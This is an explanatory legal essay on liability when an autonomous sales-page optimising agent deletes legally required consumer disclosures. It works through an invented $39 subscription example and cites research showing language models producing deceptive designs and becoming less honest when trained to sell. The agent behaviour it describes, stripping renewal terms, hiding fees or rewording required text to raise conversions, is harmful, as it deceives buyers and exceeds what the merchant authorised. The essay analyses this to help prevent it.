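# Who is liable when an autonomous agent deletes legally required text from a merchant's website

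## Required text, page-editing agents and the parties involved

Online merchants have long tested changes to their sales pages, such as a new headline or a shorter form. Software called an optimising agent can now do this by itself, in order to raise a measure that the merchant has chosen. The measure is usually the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy or sign up. The agent writes several versions of a page, known as variants, and runs a split test, which shows the variants to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. It then publishes the variants that perform better.

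Some text on a sales page is there only because the law requires it. An agent that deletes this text may both increase sales and put the page in breach of the law. The merchant (the business that sells to the consumer), the vendor (the company that supplied the agent) and the employee who set the agent up then each have a reason to blame someone else. As of late 2026, no court decision or documented incident of exactly this kind has come to light, so any answer about who is liable in the US, the UK or the EU has to be inferred from existing consumer law.

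### What counts as required text

Required text is wording that a statute or regulation obliges a seller to show a consumer, usually at a set place or moment. Much other small print looks the same but has a different purpose. A limitation of warranty, for instance, benefits the merchant by narrowing its promises about the goods. If an agent deletes that sentence, the merchant may have promised more than it meant to, and the buyer is if anything better off. When an agent deletes required text, however, the buyer loses the information and the merchant still gets the sale.

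Text is legally required if a law demands it, even when it also benefits the merchant. A cancellation policy, for example, can protect a merchant against late refund requests, but California requires subscription sellers to disclose it.

Most legally required text must also meet conditions on position, timing or prominence, so an agent that moves a sentence to the foot of the page may cause the same breach as one that deletes it.

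Subscription renewal terms are the most familiar example. In the US, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) governs "negative option" sales on the internet, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to go on paying. Under the statute, which appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), a seller may not charge a consumer unless it clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before obtaining billing information, gets express informed consent before charging, and offers a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has challenged negative option sales in many cases, including one against Triangle Media Corporation.

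ROSCA leaves the wording to the seller, but California law is more specific. The definitions in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17601* treat a free trial that turns into a paid plan as an automatic renewal. They also list what the seller must disclose, including the recurring charges and the fact that the subscription continues until the consumer cancels. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these terms must appear in visual proximity to the request for consent, and an offer with a free trial must also explain the price after the trial ends. Putting the terms only on a separate linked page would probably not be enough.

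The UK's new rules on clear information before subscription sign-up, contained in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, are not yet in force. Their start date was delayed from spring 2026 to spring 2027 and then brought forward to January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). Until then, a UK merchant whose agent drops renewal terms is subject to the general rules against misleading consumers and to older duties to inform them. The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* estimates that 3.6 million unwanted subscriptions rolled over from a free or discounted trial, and puts consumer spending on unwanted subscriptions of all kinds at £1.6 billion a year.

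A second example is the total price, where the required text may be a single number. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), prices in marketing materials should include all unavoidable charges. Suppose every buyer of a £40 ticket also has to pay a £6 booking fee. If an agent finds that "£40" sells better than "£46" and changes the displayed price, it can cause a breach without deleting a sentence.

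A third required text is the notice of the right to cancel. The UK's Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013 let many online buyers cancel if they change their minds, and require sellers to tell them about this right before they buy. The CMA advises businesses to prompt their agents to respect cancellation rights and to avoid misleading customers "both through what they do and do not say". Buyers who never read about the right may still have it, but are less likely to use it.

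The fourth example comes from New York. Where a seller uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm, the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) requires a notice with this exact wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must appear at the same time as the price and on, at or near it. Insurers and certain financial institutions are among those exempt. Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* reports that the rule took effect on 10 November 2025 after surviving a free-speech challenge. An agent can breach this duty by deleting the notice, but it can also create the duty if it starts to vary prices according to visitors' data on a page that previously needed no notice.

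The New York notice may not last. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which its sponsors call the One Fair Price Act, would remove the notice requirement and ban the pricing practice, starting 180 days after the bill becomes law. The legislature passed it in June 2026, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The governor had still not signed it in late 2026, when two of its sponsors urged her to do so in the Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, so the notice remained law. New York City's council has also approved a ban, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, and that measure was awaiting the mayor's decision.

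### An invented example: the $39 subscription

The merchant and figures in this example are invented. The merchant offers a free trial and then charges $39 a month. Its sales page includes the sentence "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel". An employee sets up an optimising agent to maximise the number of orders and lets it publish changes without approval. The agent deletes the renewal sentence because the page brings in more orders without it, although nobody at the company asked for the deletion.

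The agent first runs a split test with 10,000 visitors per variant. The page with the sentence brings 400 orders and the page without it brings 460, so the conversion rate rises from 4.0% to 4.6%. The agent then shows the shorter page to 50,000 more visitors, who place 2,300 orders. Altogether 2,760 people have ordered without seeing the sentence.

Most of the 2,760 buyers would probably have ordered anyway. At the old rate of 4.0%, the 60,000 people who saw the shorter page would have placed about 2,400 orders, so the deletion accounts for roughly 360 orders, though nobody can tell which ones. A rule about what the page must show protects all 2,760 buyers, while a claim that depends on the buyer having been misled is easier to make for some of them than for others.

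The deleted eight-word sentence contained nearly everything that California law requires the merchant to show a buyer at that point: the recurring charge, the price after the trial, and the fact that payments continue until the buyer cancels. It was also the plainest statement of the material terms under ROSCA.

### Who controls what

The merchant sells the subscription and receives the payment. The vendor supplies the agent, and the merchant's employee configures it. The consumer reads the resulting page and decides whether to enter card details, but cannot tell that other visitors saw a longer version.

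Four controls matter for liability. The first is the goal, the measure that the agent tries to raise. The second is the set of permissions, which determine which parts of the page the agent can change and which text is locked, meaning that the agent is technically unable to change it. The third is the model, the AI system that proposes the wording, together with its default settings. The fourth is the publishing step, when a variant goes live, either automatically or after somebody approves it.

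The vendor usually controls the model and decides which goals, permissions and locks the product offers. The merchant chooses among them, in practice through the employee, and the consumer controls neither the model nor these settings.

Optimizely's *Page Conversion Optimization agent* describes a commercial agent that audits a live web page and returns a list of fixes, ordered by their expected effect on conversion. Optimizely, the vendor, supplies the tools the agent uses to browse the page, read its code and analyse screenshots, and sets the default level of reasoning. The customer's administrators, or other users with the right permission, install the agent, and the customer can then adapt it or add it to a longer workflow. Other vendors may well divide these tasks differently.

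This product recommends changes but does not publish them, so it is not quite an optimising agent. If it suggested dropping the renewal sentence and a marketing manager agreed, the manager would have made the deletion, and it would be hard to argue that the software had acted on its own. The harder cases are those in which the merchant also lets the software publish the changes.

### Fault and attribution

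ROSCA seems to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. It makes charging the consumer unlawful unless the seller has provided the required text, and the section does not mention the seller's knowledge or care.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show what a careful merchant would have done, such as locking the renewal sentence or checking each variant before publication, and that this merchant did less.

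Proof of harm and proof of fault are separate requirements. Under New York's section 349-a, a court can order a seller to stop a violation without evidence that anyone was injured, and the section does not mention intent or carelessness. But the attorney general must first send a cease-and-desist letter and allow time to fix the violation, so a merchant taken to court under this section has already been warned about the missing notice, regardless of what it knew when the agent removed it.

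The One Fair Price Act would apply both approaches, one to sellers and the other to service providers. Its ban on sellers does not mention fault. A service provider, an entity that acts on behalf of another, would be exempt unless it showed "reckless disregard" of the seller's prohibited conduct, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The bill concerns pricing, but if a legislature used the same formula in a rule on required text, the merchant would be liable for the deletion regardless of fault, while a vendor that counted as a service provider would be liable only if it had ignored a serious risk.

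Attribution is the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular person or company. Every claim against a company involves this step, because a company can act only through people and machines. Strict liability still requires attribution. It makes a merchant liable however careful it was, but only for a breach that the law treats as the merchant's own.

How much it matters whose act the deletion was depends on what the statute forbids. ROSCA forbids charging the consumer without having provided the text, and in the $39 example the merchant does the charging. Under the section's wording, the sentence's absence from the page when the buyer entered her card details may be enough for a violation, and it may hardly matter whose act the deletion was. It matters much more under a rule that forbids omitting information from a page.

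The CMA holds a business responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provided the agent. Three New York City agencies took a similar position on 1 October 2026, writing that a business "cannot avoid responsibility for violations of law because of reliance on an algorithm", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). These statements describe how the authorities intend to enforce the law, and a court could in principle disagree with them.

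### Liable to whom?

The question "who is liable?" often combines three questions whose answers can differ. A buyer who paid $39 without warning wants to know who owes her the money. A regulator wants to know who broke the rule and should therefore pay a penalty or change the page. Once the refunds and penalties are paid, the merchant, the vendor and possibly the employee have to settle who bears the loss.

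Under the CMA guidance, liability to the buyer is separate from liability to the state. A business that breaks consumer protection law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might separately have to compensate the consumers affected, though refunding them would not necessarily satisfy the regulator.

The contract between the merchant and the vendor mostly determines who finally bears the loss. It may include an indemnity, which is the vendor's promise to cover the merchant's loss, or a liability cap, which limits what the merchant can recover. The buyer is not a party to that contract, and its terms ordinarily give the merchant no defense against her claim. The merchant in the $39 example could therefore owe refunds to its customers and a penalty to the state, then recover anywhere from almost none to most of the cost from the vendor.

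## How an agent that maximises sales comes to delete a required sentence

The agent in the $39 example can delete the renewal sentence without being told to. It will do so if it proposes a version without the sentence and that version sells better, or only appears to.

### The loop

*CROtomate* (rokbenko, 2026) describes a small open-source program that runs the whole cycle without a person. The program reads the page's current conversion rate from the merchant's analytics service and asks a language model for one idea, such as changing a button from "Get Started" to "Start Free Trial". The model rewrites the page's code, and the merchant's hosting service publishes the new code automatically. The program then waits for visitors, measures the conversion rate again, and either keeps the change or restores the old code. It repeats this cycle until somebody stops it. The project's public listing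 showed no sign of a following in spring 2026, so the project is evidence of how such an agent can work but not of how many merchants run one.

The sample settings tell the program to wait for at least 200 visitors and 24 hours, and to keep any change that improves the conversion rate by 2% or more. A change can easily meet that threshold by luck. On a page that converts 4% of its visitors, 200 visitors bring about eight orders, and a ninth order counts as an improvement of 12.5%. Taking the old rate of 4.0% as exact, if deleting the renewal sentence had no effect on sales, the page would still get nine or more orders about 41% of the time, and the program would keep the deletion. The program also uses only its last 20 experiments when it picks a new idea, so it could later retry a deletion that it had reversed.

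Commercial products differ mostly in who publishes the changes. The Optimizely agent only recommends them. Sherpa's agent designs and builds the variants, and a person approves each one with a click, according to the start-up's launch page on the website of its investor, Y Combinator. One customer reportedly ran 40 experiments in 30 days, some on pricing. At more than one approval a day, the person probably doesn't always compare the old text with the new.

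Keak lets merchants skip that step. Its chief executive, Fabrice (2026), writes in *How AI Is Changing Conversion Rate Optimization* that a mode called Auto Pilot writes variants, tests them, publishes the winners and starts again with no manual intervention. Teams that prefer to approve each test can use a supervised mode. Of these products, only Keak in Auto Pilot mode and the open-source program are optimising agents in the full sense.

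Keak advertises that 73% of its tests produce a winner and that Auto Pilot users gain 22.5% in conversion rate within two weeks. Sherpa advertises a lift of 15% to 20% in the first 30 days. Neither company's page supplies the data behind these numbers, and a merchant could not tell from a high success rate what the winning pages left out.

Responding for Keak to a customer worried about damage to the brand, Fabrice says that a variant wins only if it statistically outperforms the original, and that customers can restrict what the agent modifies or review its work. The restrictions and the review might help. The statistical test protects the merchant against losing sales, but it makes a required sentence more likely to be deleted if that sentence makes buyers hesitate.

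### The test in the $39 example

The invented merchant's split test, with 10,000 visitors per variant, is a better experiment than the sample settings require. Visitors placed 400 orders with the renewal sentence (4.0%) and 460 without it (4.6%).

The usual check asks how often a gap this large would appear if the sentence made no difference. Pooling the two groups gives 860 orders from 20,000 visitors, a rate of 4.3%. The standard error, which measures how far the gap between two such groups typically strays by chance, is then

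√(0.043 × 0.957 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.00287.

Dividing the observed gap of 0.006 by 0.00287 gives a z-score of about 2.09 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in roughly 4 tests out of 100. Most testing teams accept anything below 5 in 100, so an agent that follows this convention keeps the shorter page.

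The agent deletes the sentence without malfunctioning. It counts orders, and a refund, a complaint or a regulator's penalty does not reduce that number. These also come too late to affect a test that lasts a few days, because the first $39 charge comes after the free trial ends and buyers have no reason to complain before then.

More accurate arithmetic would not help either. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent in which the language model chooses which analyses to run while fixed code calculates every reported figure. This is a sensible guard against invented figures, but the figures in the $39 example are correct. Making revenue the goal instead of orders could make the problem worse, because a buyer who does not know that the plan renews may pay for several months before noticing.

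The test causes some of the harm before its result is known. By the time the result comes in, 460 people have ordered without seeing the renewal sentence, and restoring it later does not change that. If the shorter page had done badly, with 380 orders, the agent would have put the sentence back, but those 380 people would still have ordered without seeing it. The open-source program exposes more people because it compares the page before and after a change, so every visitor during the trial period sees the new version.

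Testing on simulated shoppers first can reduce this exposure. *SimGym* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents browse variants of a shop before real customers do, which could spare real buyers the variants that sell badly. But the variants that sell best in simulation would still be shown to real buyers, and if the simulation is accurate, these will often include a page without the renewal sentence.

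### Whether hiding information raises sales

All this assumes that required text reduces the merchant's sales. The best evidence concerns a fee on StubHub, a ticket resale site. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that the company ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of its US visitors saw prices with all fees included from the start, while the other half saw the fee, roughly 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout.

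Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy than visitors who saw the full price from the start, and they brought in 20.6% more revenue, partly because they picked more expensive seats. At the checkout page, where the fee appeared, they were almost 45% less likely to complete the purchase, but so many more of them had reached that page that sales still rose. Among people who had visited the site at least ten times before, showing the fee late still raised revenue by about 15%.

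The company might not have noticed the problem even if it had tracked customers for longer. Blake and colleagues found that buyers who were shown fees late were 3.3% less likely to abandon StubHub over the following 12 months. They advise caution about this figure, since a first purchase also teaches people that the site is reliable. Still, it gives merchants no reason to hope that customer loyalty will correct for what the conversion rate misses.

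StubHub then switched its whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. Its competitors had never copied its all-inclusive prices, so its tickets looked expensive by comparison, according to Pollstar's *StubHub Ditches All-In Pricing*. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued the company over hidden fees and other design tactics, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

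The StubHub case is the closest real incident found. The company tested a page that told buyers less, kept it after sales rose, and a public authority later sued over the practice. But people made the decision, not an agent, and buyers did learn the fee before they paid. If no later page in the $39 example states the renewal terms, its buyers have no similar chance to change their minds. Complete deletion might therefore have a larger effect, but the StubHub percentages should not be applied to it, because a future monthly charge is too different from an immediate ticket fee.

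Experiments by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz support the same conclusion. The law professor Dickinson (2026) reports in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that even mild manipulative designs significantly increased the take-up of dubious services, particularly among less educated participants. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to leaving were among the most effective techniques. The researchers built these designs to study manipulation, so the experiments do not show what happens when one required sentence disappears from an otherwise honest page.

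Dickinson also explains how a team can adopt a design without noticing that it won a split test by confusing people. In his extreme example, a company swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons on a mailing-list form, sign-ups increase, and the designer adopts the new form without asking why. The legal scholar Lauren Willis goes further and argues that software which optimises for profit alone will end up deceiving customers. Dickinson's weaker claim is enough for the $39 example, because the order count looks the same whether buyers liked the shorter page or did not realise they were signing up for a monthly charge.

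### Whether a language model would propose the deletion

Removing text is an ordinary thing for these products to try. In one example on Y Combinator's page, Sherpa's agent found that many visitors left a customer's site at a particular section, so it removed the section. Some visitors are also likely to leave when they reach a sentence announcing a monthly charge, and an agent following the same reasoning would select that sentence for removal.

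Some evidence also suggests that language models produce deceptive designs more often when asked to increase sales. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four language models produce 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a cart or a membership form. Some prompts stated no priority, some favoured users, and some set business goals that included maximising the conversion rate. Trained annotators found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the 1,080 results. The share was 52.5% where the prompt stated no priority and 68.3% where it set business goals.

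Much of what the annotators counted was unlike a missing legal notice, such as a brightly coloured button meant to create urgency. The most relevant finding is that, among forms that collected personal information, over 66% of membership sign-ups and 51% of account registrations had no privacy policy explaining what would happen to the data. Chen and colleagues describe such a policy as a requirement for shopping sites.

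Models do leave out required text, at least when they write a fragment of a page from scratch, though a real merchant might have the policy elsewhere on the site. The study did not test the situation in the $39 example, where the agent has an existing legal sentence in front of it and a reason to delete it. It used models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

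In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win sales makes it less honest. Two small open models wrote competing pitches for electronics products, and another language model, simulating customers, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. With one training method, a Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

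The increase is small in absolute terms. The other model, a Qwen model, improved at selling by about half a percentage point at most, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under one training method and to 1.27% under the other. Training on sales seems to have made the model less faithful to the facts without much commercial benefit, which fits poorly with the "bargain" of the title, in which a model succeeds by being dishonest.

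A more basic limitation for required text is that the experiment measured false claims and ignored omissions. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not support. El and Zou treat the untrained model's pitch, which did not mention the material, as the safe version. By that standard, a page that did not mention renewal would pass.

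### A penalty or a lock

A merchant who sees the problem may try to include the legal cost in the agent's goal. Suppose the agent scores each variant by its conversion rate and subtracts a penalty if the renewal sentence is missing. It will delete the sentence whenever the gain in conversion exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 percentage points, the shorter page in the $39 example scores 4.6 − 0.5 = 4.1, which still beats the 4.0 of the page with the sentence. A penalty of one point would keep the sentence in this test, but another variant without the sentence that raised conversion to 5.2% would score 4.2 and win.

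Raising the penalty λ only increases how much the agent must gain in sales before it deletes the sentence. The merchant has in effect allowed the agent to break the law whenever the gain is large enough. The sentence is most likely to be deleted where it matters most to buyers, because removing it there gains the most orders. The true legal cost would be hard to estimate, and even a perfect estimate would permit every profitable breach.

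If the required sentence is locked, the agent still maximises the conversion rate, but only over pages that contain the sentence, so it cannot delete the sentence however much that would raise the rate.

A model may not follow a written instruction, even though the instruction can look like a lock in a settings menu. The open-source program inserts the merchant's written rules into the model's prompt before every experiment, and separately keeps a list of files that the agent cannot edit. rokbenko warns that cheaper models may ignore the written rules. According to the documentation, the default rules forbid changes to pricing and permit changes to headlines, but do not mention legal wording. A model could read them as either forbidding or permitting changes to "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel".

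In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce deceptive designs by changing the model's instructions. With no special instruction, 54.2% of the website components they retested had a deceptive design. The share was 48.6% when the prompt told the model to avoid deception, and 45.8% when it listed forbidden practices, including hiding important information. With a longer list of human values, such as informed consent, the share was 38.9%, still more than a third of the components. With 72 components for each prompt, these differences were not statistically significant.

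A file lock is stronger, but it applies to the whole file. If the renewal sentence is in the same file as the headline, the merchant must either lock both or move the sentence into its own file. Moving it would take a developer perhaps an hour, which may matter if the merchant claims to have taken reasonable precautions.

Another option is to reject bad variants before anyone sees them. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an industrial system that designs recommendation strategies, checks each one against fixed rules and submits it for review before deployment. The human experts look only for system-level risks and do not reassess the expected benefit. A merchant could check sales page variants in the same way, with a rule that blocks any variant lacking the renewal sentence. Because the check comes before the split test, it would also protect the 460 buyers.

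### Losing the text without deleting it

Locking the words does not guarantee that a buyer reads them. The open-source program's sample settings let the agent edit style files, which control size, colour and position. An agent could shrink the renewal sentence, make it pale grey or move it below the order button without changing the locked file that contains it. It could also put the sentence in a panel that opens on a click. Sherpa's agent did something similar when it replaced a set of cards showing a customer's product features with a collapsed section that took up less space.

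An agent can remove required information by summarising it. To shorten a page, it might change "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel" to "Cancel any time". The new sentence may be true, but it omits the price and the automatic renewal. A check for the word "cancel" alone would not detect the omission.

An agent that redesigns a page may leave out required text without deleting anything. Sherpa advertises that its agent can build a new landing page for every advertisement. If the model writes such a page from scratch and omits the renewal terms, comparing old and new code won't reveal the omission, because there is no old page. The findings of Chen and colleagues apply most directly to this case.

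Translation carries a similar risk. Saying in the Spanish version that the plan "can be renewed" at $39 a month makes an automatic charge sound optional. The English page is still correct, so an employee who reads only English will probably not notice the error.

A check therefore has to examine every version of the page as the visitor sees it. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, proposes automatic checks that would flag low-contrast text, unequal buttons and manipulative phrases in AI-generated pages before release. Harms such as a free trial that becomes a paid plan without warning, as happens on the $39 page once the sentence is deleted, score highest on the proposed severity scale. Lin has published a plan for testing these ideas but no results yet. A contrast check should catch the pale grey text fairly reliably, but catching the Spanish mistranslation probably requires a reviewer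 who knows both Spanish and the subscription terms.

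## The defence that the software acted on its own

If a buyer or a regulator complains about the missing renewal sentence, the merchant in the $39 example has a reply that is at least partly true. Nobody at the company wanted the sentence gone, and nobody read the shorter page before it went live. The autonomy defence turns these facts into an argument that the merchant is not liable, because the software acted on its own. It has three premises and a conclusion:

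1. The agent chose to delete the sentence.
2. Nobody at the merchant chose to delete it.
3. A company answers only for what its people choose.
4. Therefore the merchant does not answer for the deletion.

Whether the agent "chose" anything is doubtful. A language model proposed a page without the required sentence, and a fixed rule kept that page because it brought in more orders. The proposal may count as a choice, but the rule only compares numbers, and the merchant accepted it by switching the agent on. If the agent chose nothing, it is a tool, and people are usually responsible for what their tools do.

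Nobody at the merchant chose to delete that sentence, but the employee chose the goal, let the agent edit that part of the page and let it publish without approval. Suppose a shop manager tells a temporary worker to clear away whatever slows down the queue at the till, and later finds the refund notice in the bin. Her instruction covered the notice even though she did not choose to throw it away.

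The merchant's position is better if it told the agent in writing to leave legal wording alone and the agent deleted it anyway. That may not be enough to avoid liability, because an employee's disobedience does not ordinarily release the employer from liability if the act was part of the job.

The defence depends most on the claim that a company is liable only for what its people choose, which is false. Careless people seldom choose the harm they cause, so the claim would abolish corporate liability for negligence. It would also exempt companies from statutes that impose liability without fault. A weaker version of the claim is that a company is liable only for harm its people cause by choice or carelessness. That principle is reasonable for many kinds of legal claim, but it does not clear the merchant. A court would still have to ask how the employee set up the agent and whether a careful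 merchant would have locked the sentence. The software's autonomy would then be one of several factors in deciding whether the merchant took enough care.

### A computer that reinstated an insurance policy

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit dealt with an early form of the defence in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office, but he did not mention the accident or when he had received the payment.

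Staff there entered the payment into the company's computer. The computer had no data about the accident or the time of payment, and it issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October. It did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that the policy did not cover him.

State Farm had the right to refuse cover for an accident that happened before it received payment, and the dispute was about whether it had waived that right. Under Kansas law, a waiver had to be intentional, and the party waiving the right had to know the facts. State Farm argued that the reinstatement came from "the inexorable processes of a computer", so it had not waived the right intentionally.

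The court rejected this argument and blamed the errors and oversights of State Farm's own people, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." A claims adjuster and the claims superintendent knew about the accident by 6 October, and the court treated their knowledge as the company's, even though the office that processed the payment may have heard too late to stop the computer. The court also held that the reinstatement was avoidable. If Dame had mentioned the accident, staff would never have entered the payment, and if he had given the time, the policy would have restarted at that time.

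The State Farm case is fairly similar to the $39 example. State Farm's computer lacked a fact that the staff could have supplied, and the optimising agent had no information that the law required the renewal sentence. The court made the company, rather than the customer, bear the consequences of the missing data.

*Bockhorst* is only a ruling on waiver in insurance law, and it does not show that a company knows or intends everything its software does. State Farm lost partly because its employees knew about the accident before the notice went out, whereas nobody at the merchant knew that the agent had deleted the sentence. But the court did accept that a party with good reason to inquire counts as knowing what the inquiry would have revealed. If the agent's dashboard listed the deletion beside a 15% rise in orders, a court that followed this reasoning might treat the merchant as knowing about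 the deletion from then on.

The court also assumed that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, with the data they give it. That was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1969, but it is less accurate for a language model, whose developers wrote no instruction to delete renewal sentences. A merchant could therefore argue that *Bockhorst* applies only where there is an identifiable human mistake. Often there would be one, such as the employee's failure to lock the sentence.

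A Canadian formulation suits such software better. In *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications*, a judge in British Columbia adopted a passage from a textbook by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman, who describes the ruling in a commentary on later case law. According to the passage, a computer program is a tool with no will of its own, and the necessary intention lies in "the programming and use of the computer". The judge added, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

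The word "use" matters because the merchant used the agent on its own sales page to get more orders, even if nobody programmed the deletion. This makes it hard to call the deletion somebody else's act, though it does not prove the intention to mislead buyers that some legal rules require.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A more recent and widely reported case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns an airline's chatbot. The facts here come from the small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within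 90 days of the ticket's issue.

The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply, booked a flight out and later a flight back, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

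The tribunal used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, though many accounts say the airline itself argued this. According to paragraph 27 of the decision, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. The airline's argument was broader and stranger than that, because it would also have covered a human employee who gave a customer the wrong information by telephone.

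Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He did not examine who had chosen the words. On this reasoning, the merchant in the $39 example has a weaker case than the airline did, because an ordinary sales page looks even less like a separate entity than a chatbot does.

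Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms. The airline described these terms without producing them, so it had not proved a contractual defence (paragraph 31). The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a suitable term could have protected the airline. Sookman notes that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability, although such disclaimers are common for chatbots.

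The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. It accepted Moffatt's evidence that the bereavement fare was about C$380 per flight, because the airline had offered no other figure. It calculated that both flights would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and subtracted this from the C$1,630.36 it said Moffatt had paid. Both totals are wrong by C$10. On the decision's own figures, the tickets cost C$1,640.36 and the reduced fares would have come to C$969.48, so the award seems to be C$20 too low. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

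### How far *Moffatt* reaches

The chatbot gave Moffatt wrong information, whereas the $39 page has no information about renewal. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless statement that misleads someone who relies on it. Silence is not usually a misrepresentation, so a buyer who used *Moffatt* alone would have to argue that the rest of the page created a false impression, for example by advertising a free trial in large type without mentioning a later charge.

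A statutory duty to disclose removes this difficulty. If a statute requires the merchant to state the renewal terms before it charges the buyer, leaving them out can be a breach even if everything else on the page is true. The statute requires someone to provide the information, and the reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that this is the company whose website it is.

A buyer can also rely on *Moffatt* if the renewal terms survive elsewhere on the site. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why Moffatt should have known which part to trust. A merchant whose agent had deleted the sentence from the sales page but left it in the full terms and conditions would be making much the same argument. Rules on where required text must appear, such as California's, may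 defeat that argument on their own.

The claim in *Moffatt* also required proof of carelessness. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not explain what the airline should have done. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that it could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been negligent even though the answer was wrong. He expects later cases to focus on this point.

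A merchant could therefore lose the autonomy argument and still defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took care. It might show that it had locked the required sentence, that the lock failed because of a fault it could not have detected, and that an employee checked the page every morning. Showing that the agent acted alone would add little, and would probably hurt the merchant if nobody had looked at the page for a month. Under a statute that imposes liability without fault, even good evidence of care might not be enough.

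Moffatt also had to prove reliance and loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight, partly because Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and then kept pursuing the refund. Few of the buyers in the $39 example could offer comparable evidence, since most would probably have ordered anyway.

The decision also does not bind any court. The Civil Resolution Tribunal exists to resolve disputes quickly, cheaply and informally, and it may accept evidence that a court would not admit. It decided this dispute on written submissions. Moffatt acted without a lawyer, and an employee presented the airline's case. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, says the rules on AI and corporate liability will probably not come from a small claims court.

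No later decision citing *Moffatt* had been found by late 2026, although a full search of a legal citation database might find one. Academic lawyers have taken an interest in the case, including St-Hilaire (2025) in *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable*, a comment in the University of British Columbia's law review. For now, the decision's influence outside the tribunal depends on whether other judges find its reasoning persuasive.

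In an update to his commentary, Sookman cites a report that Air Canada did not use AI to develop the chatbot. He concludes that, if so, the decision only confirms older law about programmed computers and offers no insight into AI chatbots. That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and did so without knowing how the software worked. The same reason applies to a page that a language model rewrote, though a higher court could decide that the difference between the technologies matters.

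### What the FTC has said about blaming the software

The claim that the FTC has rejected automation as a defence rests mainly on a blog post and a settled case. The post, "Keep your AI claims in check", appeared on 27 February 2023 and was aimed mostly at companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, identifies the post's writer as Michael Atleson, an attorney in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices.

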